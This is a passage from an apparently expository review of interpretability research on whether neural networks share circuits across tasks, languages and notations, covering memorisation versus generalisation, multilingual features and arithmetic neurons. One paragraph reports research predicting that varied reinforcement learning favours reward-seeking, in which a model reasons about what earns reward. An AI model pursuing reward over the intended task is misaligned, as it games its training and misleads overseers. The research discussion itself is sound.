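The MLP and the head compete because both equations contain the factor c₁. As the MLP memorises, c₁ falls and both components learn more slowly, because less error remains to correct. If the MLP finishes memorising first, c₁ reaches zero and the head never learns to copy. With more training items, the MLP takes longer to memorise, which gives the head time to learn to copy first. The time the head needs is exponentially sensitive to its starting values, so different runs near the threshold end differently.

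Capacity can still matter if the MLP is too small to memorise every item. In that case c₁ never reaches zero, and the model predicts that the head will eventually learn to copy. Nguyen and Reddy therefore say that the network's architecture determines whether capacity or learning speed sets the threshold, and in the network they studied it was learning speed.

The higher thresholds of larger models in the regression experiments therefore have two possible explanations. They look like an effect of capacity, but larger networks may also memorise faster. Raventós and colleagues did not try to identify the circuits in their models.

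In Nguyen and Reddy's account, the copying circuit, which is the general solution, grows in a different part of the network from the memorising circuit and takes over before that circuit is complete. It does not form by merging memorised solutions. A general planner could likewise replace a collection of narrow circuits without any of them fusing. Researchers who tracked the narrow circuits through training would then see a new circuit appear and the old ones lose their influence, rather than a gradual rise in overlap between the old ones.

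### Loss against complexity

Speed explains when a general solution appears in one small network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address the broader question of why a network would adopt a solution that fits its training data less well. They argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that training balances loss, the error on the training data, against the solution's complexity. They studied regression, a version of the item-label task, and a third problem in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. In the urn problem, the network can remember the urns from training or count the balls drawn so far.

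In all three settings, the networks' behaviour mostly resembled one of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the current task is one from the training data, and the generalising predictor assumes it could be any task from the wider distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the two. A predictor gets more weight the better it explains the training data and the simpler it is.

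An example with made-up numbers shows how this can produce a threshold. Suppose the general method takes 2,000 bits to describe, while memorising takes 20 bits per task. Suppose also that, with D training tasks, memorising saves 100/D bits of error on each training sequence. This saving shrinks as D grows because a longer list of tasks reveals less about the current one. Memorising becomes worthwhile once its savings across all training sequences exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

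| Training tasks | Extra bits needed to memorise | Bits saved per sequence | Sequences needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 24,000 |
| 800 | 14,000 | 0.125 | 112,000 |

After 50,000 training sequences, a network trained on 200 or 400 tasks would have memorised them, but one trained on 800 would use the general method. With fewer than 100 tasks, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so the network would memorise from the start. Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula is more elaborate because they also assume that loss falls as a power of the amount of training data.

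With three fitted parameters, their formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit it. The formula does not use the networks' weights, so it describes their behaviour without identifying the circuits that produce it. The same outputs could come from two competing circuits, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, or from a single circuit that changes gradually.

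### General solutions that fade

In the illustrative table, a network trained on 400 tasks starts with the general method and stops using it after 24,000 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar change in real networks trained on intermediate numbers of tasks, which behaved first like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. They also found that the time before this change grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The same is true in the table, where doubling the tasks from 400 to 800 multiplies the break-even point by almost five.

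Nguyen and Reddy's model suggests how a network could lose a skill that it still uses. After the head has learned to copy, little error remains, so the MLP memorises much more slowly but doesn't stop. Once it has memorised enough, copying no longer reduces the error by much, and weight decay shrinks the head's weights until copying disappears. In their experiments this happened when weight decay was stronger on the attention weights than on the MLP, so whether a network loses the skill may depend on how developers set up training.

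The regression models give mixed evidence about whether every general solution is temporary. Raventós and colleagues found that small models trained on up to about 1,000 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The training step at which they turned away grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Models trained on several thousand tasks kept approaching ridge regression until the end, even when the researchers quadrupled training to two million steps, although they would have turned away within the training run if they had followed the same trend.

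Raventós and colleagues took this break in the trend as evidence of a real change in how the networks learn. Under the loss–complexity account, the networks might still return to memorising, but only after much longer training, and no finite run can rule that out. For planning, the risk of such a return would be greatest when a model trains repeatedly on a moderate number of tasks. The model could then contain a general planner halfway through training but only a set of narrow solutions at the end, so researchers who examined only the final model would miss the planner.

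### The number of tasks and their spread

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks but drew them all from the same distribution as the test tasks. Adding tasks from a narrower distribution would not have the same effect. Suppose the first number in every training vector were exactly 1. The best method for the training data would always set that number to 1, so it would fail on a task where the number was −1. Adding a million more such vectors would not correct this, because the network could fit them all without estimating the first number.

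The statistics within each prompt can matter too. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the numbers of plus and minus labels in a prompt normally differ by chance, and the last item is slightly more likely to have whichever label is more common. This small correlation pushes the attention head in the right direction early in training. When the researchers analysed prompts with exactly equal numbers of each label, but the same number of items to memorise, they found the head could also settle into a worse solution, depending on its starting values.

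Work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, has begun to vary the amount and type of diversity separately. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces Banyan, a set of environments that can combine simple elements into billions of tasks. When the distribution of tasks changed, greater diversity helped agents transfer what they had learned, both to new tasks and back to old ones, but it made them worse at continuing to learn through a series of such changes. An agent that transfers between tasks may therefore not have acquired a mechanism it can keep extending.

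### Strategies that work across environments

Reinforcement learning also favours widely useful strategies, for a reason unrelated to storage space. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

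An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, sets out the intuition in a toy model. In each environment a model uses a general strategy with probability p and otherwise relies on local habits. If the general strategy earns an average reward of g and the local habits earn l, the expected reward is

pg + (1 − p)l

Training changes all three quantities, and improvements in one environment may transfer to others. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can improve both the general strategy and the local habits. If the developer spreads the updates over 20 environments, each gets 50, and only the 50 updates in their own environment improve local habits that don't transfer. If half the benefit of each update to the general strategy carries over to the other environments, the strategy gets the equivalent of 50 + 0.5 × 950 = 525 updates in each environment.

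In the toy model, the general strategy wins once the number of environments passes a critical value, which is higher if the model being trained rarely uses the strategy at first. The result assumes that the strategy has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post warns against taking the details seriously, partly because the toy model treats local and general skills as independent. One commenter argued that a general strategy which depends on local skill in each environment might not be learned at all. That objection is relevant to planning because even a general planner needs to know what actions do in each domain.

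These arguments are about strategies rather than circuits, and a model that plans in every environment could still have a separate planning circuit for each. The more that training in one environment helps in another, the more likely the model is to use some of the same machinery in both, but they might share only a single useful part. Another commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too.

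### How far the analogy extends to planning

The regression tasks were unusually easy to unify. They all have the same format, differ only in the eight numbers of w, and can be solved by the same exact method, ridge regression, which needs no extra machinery for an additional task. Finding a rhyme, choosing a route and working out what a program must return may share no such formula. If adapting a general planner to each domain took as much machinery as building a separate narrow planner, the general planner would never become more compact than the set of narrow ones, however many domains were added.

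The stored solution also differs from a collection of narrow planning circuits, because only its stored vectors are specific to a task. For every task, the weighted average compares each stored vector with the examples and then averages, so a network that computed it would already have a good deal of shared machinery. Going from there to ridge regression means dropping the list of vectors, whereas merging planners for rhyme and code would mean finding a procedure that suits both.

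A navigation experiment comes closer to planning, and its agent learned the general solution last. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third phase, it went straight to the cheese.

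As the agent improved, the estimated complexity of its solution rose in steps. The estimate reflects how much of the surrounding weight space performs about as well, which is also the basis for the argument that training favours compact solutions. By this measure, the rule that worked for any cheese location was more complex than the earlier habits. In the regression and item-label tasks, however, networks trained on many tasks could avoid the complexity of a long list by learning the general method. Whether a general planner would be simpler therefore depends on whether it replaces a few crude habits that are often good enough or a large number of detailed solutions.

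## The same problem in another language or notation

In the regression experiments, a general method replaced a long list of stored tasks. Something similar could happen in large language models, because ordinary text presents the same problem in many forms. People ask for antonyms in English and in Chinese, and they write sums in digits, words and code. A model could learn to handle each form separately, or it could convert them all into a common internal form and solve the problem once. These problems don't involve planning, but the steps to the answer are the same in every form, so if networks reuse machinery anywhere, they should do it here.

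### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, to complete the phrase "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the model answered with a word for "large" in the language of the prompt. To trace how it did so, they used a cross-layer transcoder, the variant in which each feature can feed every later layer, with 30 million features. The circuits for the three prompts had the same outline:

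1. At the word "small", or its French or Chinese equivalent, features for small size become active.
2. At the end of the prompt, features for antonyms become active.
3. Together, these activate features for largeness.
4. Features that track the language of the text, such as one that responds to an opening quotation mark in French, steer the output towards that language's word for "large".

The computation therefore has three parts: an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and a language. Lindsey and colleagues changed each part without changing the other two. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's original language. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in that language.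 Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

The synonym edit required activations well above normal. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the features have the same function in each.

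Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep only the features that most influence the answer. A feature can be active on the French prompt but contribute little to the French answer, so the count of 20 overstates how much of the working circuit the languages share. The count of 10 may understate it, because a feature drops out if it falls just below the cutoff in one language. Neither count covers the whole circuit, because the researchers had already left out the language-specific features.

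Their method also misses an important step, because it takes attention patterns as given and the antonym features act partly by changing those patterns. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

### How much translations share

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the antonym prompts were typical by collecting paragraphs on many topics, each with a French and a Chinese translation. They recorded which features became active anywhere in each paragraph and calculated the Jaccard overlap between each pair of languages at each layer. They then compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

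The comparison with unrelated paragraphs matters because some features are active on almost any text. Suppose a paragraph and its translation each activate 1,000 features in some layer and have 400 in common. Their overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25. If unrelated paragraphs have 200 in common, their overlap is 200/1,800, or 0.11, so only the difference can come from shared meaning.

Translations overlapped most in the middle layers and least in the first and last layers, where a model handles the words of a particular language. The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller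 model does, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

Two models are too few to establish how sharing across languages changes with model size. The difference between them could reflect a steady rise, a single jump at some size, or chance variation between training runs. The models may also have trained on different amounts of French and Chinese. The transcoders could affect the result too, since one with finer features might split a shared concept into several language-specific features.

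A comparison of five models gives little support to a simple effect of size. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had each model solve grade-school maths problems in six languages and kept the problems it got right in all six. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input activations rather than an MLP block's output. Each autoencoder allowed at most 128 active features at a time, and they counted how many of these were active on the same problem in two languages.

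| Model | Parameters | Features shared between languages, range across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |

The two Qwen models follow nearly the same path through their layers, although one is more than twice the size of the other. Models of similar size from different developers differ far more, which led Bogdanov and Huang to suggest that architecture matters more than scale. Training data could also explain these differences. All five models are small, so the results don't rule out increased sharing in larger models.

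Most of Gemma's high overlap can't reflect the content of a particular problem, because its active features overlapped by about 90% even between different maths problems. In all the models, the most consistently shared features tended to mark the structure of the text, such as the end of a sentence or a phrase that introduces the answer. The strongest were active near the point where the model finishes reasoning and gives its answer, not in the middle of a calculation.

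Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features are interchangeable. They ran a model on a problem in one language, replaced the values of the shared features with those from another language, and measured how much its next-token prediction changed. They then trained a second set of autoencoders to make features more alike across languages. This raised the measured similarity in nearly every layer of every model, but in Gemma the swaps disrupted predictions more in all 16 layers tested. A model can therefore activate the same features for two languages but use them differently in each.

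Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap between translations also rises with the length of the text. Longer texts might collect more stray activations, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To separate these explanations, they compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, as one would expect if representations become more specific to the subject as the text goes on. They describe these results as preliminary, but the findings mean that overlap figures from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

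### Sharing during training

Work on models trained for the purpose can hold more constant. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

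Here pᵢ is the fraction of the feature's activity that falls in language i. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one split equally among all five scores 1. The average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The proportion of English made little difference to this pattern.

In a 4-layer model the scores were about the same in every layer, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall appears only above a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models also trained on different data, simple stories translated into the five languages, while the 12-layer models trained on web text, so either difference could be responsible. The same rise and fall also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, which is several times larger than the 12-layer models.

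Sharing between languages can increase during training while a model's size stays fixed. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied checkpoints from BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. Early in the training of a 560-million-parameter version, a probe could identify the language of a text from any layer. By the end, the probe's accuracy had fallen sharply in the early and middle layers, to 57% in the first. The language was still identifiable from the final layers, which have to produce words in a particular language.

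Riemenschneider and Frank then took 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", and measured how well each MLP neuron's activity predicted that a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, the neurons that predicted a concept well in one language were mostly different from those that predicted it well in another. Later in training, the two sets overlapped much more, particularly for related languages and those that share a script. The shared neurons also affected the model's output. When the researchers activated neurons they had selected using Spanish text, the trained model wrote about the corresponding concept in English.

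This is closer to a merger than anything found by comparing finished models, because sharing rises within a single network. But it does not show whether neurons that began with one language took on others, or whether new shared neurons displaced the old ones, as the copying circuit displaces memorisation in Nguyen and Reddy's account.

Riemenschneider and Frank favour compression as the cause of this sharing, because a model with limited capacity doesn't have room for separate representations of every language. If capacity were the main influence, larger models should share less, yet Anthropic found more sharing in the larger of its two models. The two findings are compatible if larger models also learn each language better, since a model can't connect a French word to a shared concept until it has learned what the word means.

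### English as the default

Features shared across languages can still favor one of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on additional features that promote a specific word in a specific language. English quotation marks promote the English answer indirectly, by suppressing features that would suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

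Activation patching in other models supports the same conclusion. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they did the same with a successful run on an unrelated sentence.

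In the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B, copying activations from runs that translated into English switched most outputs to English from about layer 16. Runs on an unrelated sentence worked just as well at this depth, so the patch supplied the output language, not the sentence's meaning. From layer 17, runs on the matching sentence worked better. The choice of a specific non-English language appeared only at around layer 24.

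Content appeared at the same position in a four-choice reading test. Copying from a run where the model had correctly answered the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a run on a different question gave about 26%, close to chance. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of events in two other models, at different depths.

The shared middle layers can also form without English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English, and its scores rose and fell through the layers in the same way. English probably has a privileged place in other models because ordinary training data contains so much of it. A common internal form can therefore develop around whichever language is most frequent, without being neutral between languages.

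### One addition feature in many settings

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what the shared machinery computes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that its last digit is 5, which together give 95. The 5 comes from what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

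The same feature is active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which a period begins at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. Another is a table of costs that rise by a nearly constant amount each month. A third is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

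In the citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, which should give a last digit of 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps determine the last digit there, as it does in a plain sum. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and finds the two numbers to add remains unexplained.

The same addition mechanism can also produce either a final answer or an intermediate step in a longer calculation. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output "9", but other features, which respond to the form of the expression, lead it to use the 9 in a multiplication instead.

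In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of reuse to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They compared plain sums with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving around an internal circle of twelve months.

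The researchers searched separately in each task for the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely along those directions. They found 28 for plain addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the calendar and clock neurons were among the 28 for addition, except for one in the hours task. The Jaccard overlaps with addition are therefore 0.57 for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours. Months and addition share 16 neurons, while random sets of the same sizes would share 0.03 on average, because the layer has about 14,000 neurons.

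Some of these neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and others track its remainder after division by 5, 10 or a larger round number. These divisors suit decimal numbers but not a twelve-month year or a seven-day week, which is further evidence that the model is doing plain addition.

Interventions support this account:

- Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.
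- Copying the relevant part of the residual stream from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model tend to answer "February".
- Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made it tend to answer "14".

On questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the state copied in the last kind of patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. This suggests that the shared addition had often worked and the model failed later, when it had to turn a number like 30 into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that conversion, so the model may use separate machinery for it in each task.

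The overlaps Feucht and colleagues found are much higher than the median of 0.122 that Desai and Pendharkar found for tasks of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two studies used different models and different search criteria. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write the sum, while Desai and Pendharkar looked for sets of neurons sufficient to perform a whole task within one layer. Those sets could include neurons specific to months or musical notes, which would lower the overlap even if the tasks shared an adder.

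### Sums in digits and in words

A shared circuit is useful only if the model can access it from the format in which a problem is written. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English and "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa" in Italian.

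To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the altered one. They took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it works even in formats where the model usually fails.

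The table compares the measured overlaps with the chance level for circuits of this size, about 0.005, and converts each overlap into the fraction of neurons the circuits share.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Neurons shared | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 29 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 16 |
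| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 14 |

If the important neurons were all in the same quarter of the network, the chance level would be about 0.020, and overlap with the digit circuit would be seven times chance for English and three to four times chance for Spanish and Italian. But the English overlap, 0.145, is close to the 0.16 that Li and Subramani found between two searches for the same task's neurons, so the digit and English circuits may share a good deal more than the measured overlap. The comparison is rough because Li and Subramani used different models and circuit sizes.

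Models were most accurate in the formats whose circuits overlapped most with the digit circuit. Across models, those whose English circuit was more like their digit circuit were also better at sums written in English words (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (r = 0.58) and Italian (r = 0.47), and with only 13 models, the Italian result could be due to chance.

These correlations don't show that growth causes sharing. The analysis relates overlap to accuracy, not size, and larger models tend to be more accurate for many reasons. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model that gets 93% of Italian sums wrong may often not be adding at all. Its Italian "circuit" would then be partly a circuit for guessing and have little in common with a working adder.

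Results for individual problems help separate these possibilities. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly the digit circuit contributed to the answer. The circuit contributed more to correct answers than to wrong ones in every case with enough correct answers to test. The model almost always failed when the circuit contributed very little, and success was more likely but far from certain when it contributed a lot.

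If the models had a separate, working adder for Italian or Spanish, they should sometimes answer correctly without the digit circuit, but they almost never did. The low average overlaps therefore look more like unreliable access to one adder than like several adders.

The contribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also patched the digit circuit directly. They ran each problem with the signs exchanged, gave the circuit's neurons the values they take on the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the shift was larger on problems the model could solve. Random neurons predicted success much less well.

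In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers balanced the problem sets so that the model got 80% right in every format. A circuit found in any one format, not only digits, predicted success in all the others. When they built the digit circuit only from problems the model had got wrong, it predicted little or nothing. The formats therefore seem to share the machinery of successful addition, not just neurons that respond to numbers.

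De Varda and colleagues point out that their method identifies which neurons a model uses, not the algorithm those neurons carry out. Two formats could use the same neurons in different ways.

### Symbols, code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked more closely at what the shared neurons do. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. In each format they ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on correct answers, then kept those that ranked highly in all three.

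In the largest model, Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction. Fixing each remaining MLP neuron in the later layers at its average activity did little damage once the shared set contained a few hundred neurons per layer. Removing the shared set did far more damage than removing an equal number of random neurons. The tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they don't show whether the three formats also share the steps for reading the problem and bringing the numbers together.

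The researchers then looked at calculations that the model got right in code or in a word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failing one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a common circuit rather than from different circuits.

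The repair rate is weaker evidence of shared computation than it appears, because the transplant may have copied a finished answer. It included neurons from layer 16 and above, and a probe could read the answer from this model's residual stream from layer 19 onwards. If the transplant did copy a finished answer, the two formats must encode answers compatibly, but they could still compute them differently.

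Naganna and colleagues also tested whether the shared neurons perform the same computation in each format. Earlier work had found that arithmetic neurons follow simple rules, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or has a certain remainder. The researchers labelled each shared neuron with the types of rule it followed in each format. A neuron could have several labels, and on average 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same ones in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition, against about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Partial agreement was much more common, and the labels in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. Most shared neurons thus seem to perform similar, but often not identical, computations in each format.

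Averaged over the four operations, exact agreement rose with model size, from about 17% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 3-billion one and 31% in the 8-billion one. This fits the idea that larger models share more machinery, although the trend did not hold for multiplication, where the smallest model scored slightly above the middle one. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a scaling law, and agreement may be lower in smaller models simply because their neurons are harder to label consistently.

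### Why this is easier than merging planners

When only the form of a problem changes, a model needs far fewer circuits if it shares them across forms. Suppose a model must perform 100 operations in 10 languages. It would need 1,000 circuits if each combination had its own. With a common internal form, it needs 100 circuits for the operations, 10 to convert input and 10 to convert output, or 120 in all. The operations themselves don't have to change. Addition, for example, takes the same steps whether the numbers arrive as digits or as Italian words.

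The experiments on languages and notations therefore support the idea that networks share parts, with many inputs leading to the same computation. Merging planners is harder because different tasks can require different searches. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, but translating a poem into Python would not turn the search for a rhyme into a search for the value a program must return. A network could convert every language into a common form and still keep separate planners for poetry and code.

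A retargetable planner needs goals from different sources in a standard format, and this is the part of it that these experiments support. Claude's antonym operation accepts "hot" in place of "small" in any of three languages. Llama's adder goes further by accepting months, weekdays and hours, which it first turns into numbers. But its input is always a pair of quantities to add, so the procedure never has to change. A single planner for rhyme and code would need one procedure that could find both a line leading to a chosen word and a series of instructions leading to a chosen value.

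## Different tasks: shared components and separate neurons

Adding in words and adding in digits are the same task in two notations. Sharing is harder to achieve and to measure when the tasks differ. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure it in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found that two seemingly unrelated tasks used mostly the same attention heads, and concluded that the model was reusing one general procedure. Later researchers added controls and examined smaller units, and found much more separation between tasks.

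### Two tasks and one copying circuit

In the first task, the model completes a passage such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to". The right answer is Matthew, the name that occurs only once. In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

Wang and colleagues had already found a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one head on another head or on the output. It works like this:

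1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name.
3. Mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to into the output, therefore attend to "Matthew".

The colour circuit begins and ends in the same way. Heads detect that "pencil" occurs in both the list and the question, and mover heads copy "blue" into the output. In between, the other circuit uses inhibition heads to make the mover heads ignore the repeated word. The colour circuit instead uses "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the repeated word, "pencil", to the end of the prompt. This information directs the mover heads to the right colour.

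Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of the circuits, 25 belonged to both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads. The three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, were only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit.

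GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three listed colours. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues tried to repair the circuit by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they adjusted only the inhibition heads, and to 78.1% when they adjusted only the negative mover.

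The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The mover heads' response is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as it does for names, although the model normally uses it poorly in the colour task. The two tasks share components, but the step between those components differs.

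The researchers checked whether any two tasks would overlap this much. They traced circuits for completing a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first, and for naming a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the year circuit, three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. Of the 16 components in the capital circuit, four were in both the name and colour circuits, and all four were mover heads. So not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. However, the researchers didn't test whether removing the circuit for one task would leave performance on an unrelated task intact, and their comparison of names and colours covered only attention heads, not MLP blocks.

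In a preliminary test on larger models, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output were the same for names and colours in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. The merging hypothesis would not predict this drop. Yet five of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL, four movers and one negative mover, behaved the same way on the colour task, where they were less important. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. Ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads is a small sample, but the result suggests that a larger model can keep the same kind of procedure while relying on different heads.

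### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani ran the missing test, removing the circuits of unrelated tasks as well as related ones to measure specificity.

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the same name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models came from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every unit. They defined the task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

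They did all this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and two kinds of unit, components and MLP neurons. The last column of the table gives the median fraction of a single prompt's important units that belonged to the circuit for the whole task.

| Units | Attribution method | Specificity, in percentage points | Units in common with the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
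| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

For components, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. For neurons, removing the task's own circuit did nearly 30 points more damage than removing another task's. Setting activations to zero can push a model into states it never normally enters, but the result also held when the researchers used average activations instead. Specificity was then 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

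The overlaps between circuits follow the same pattern. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

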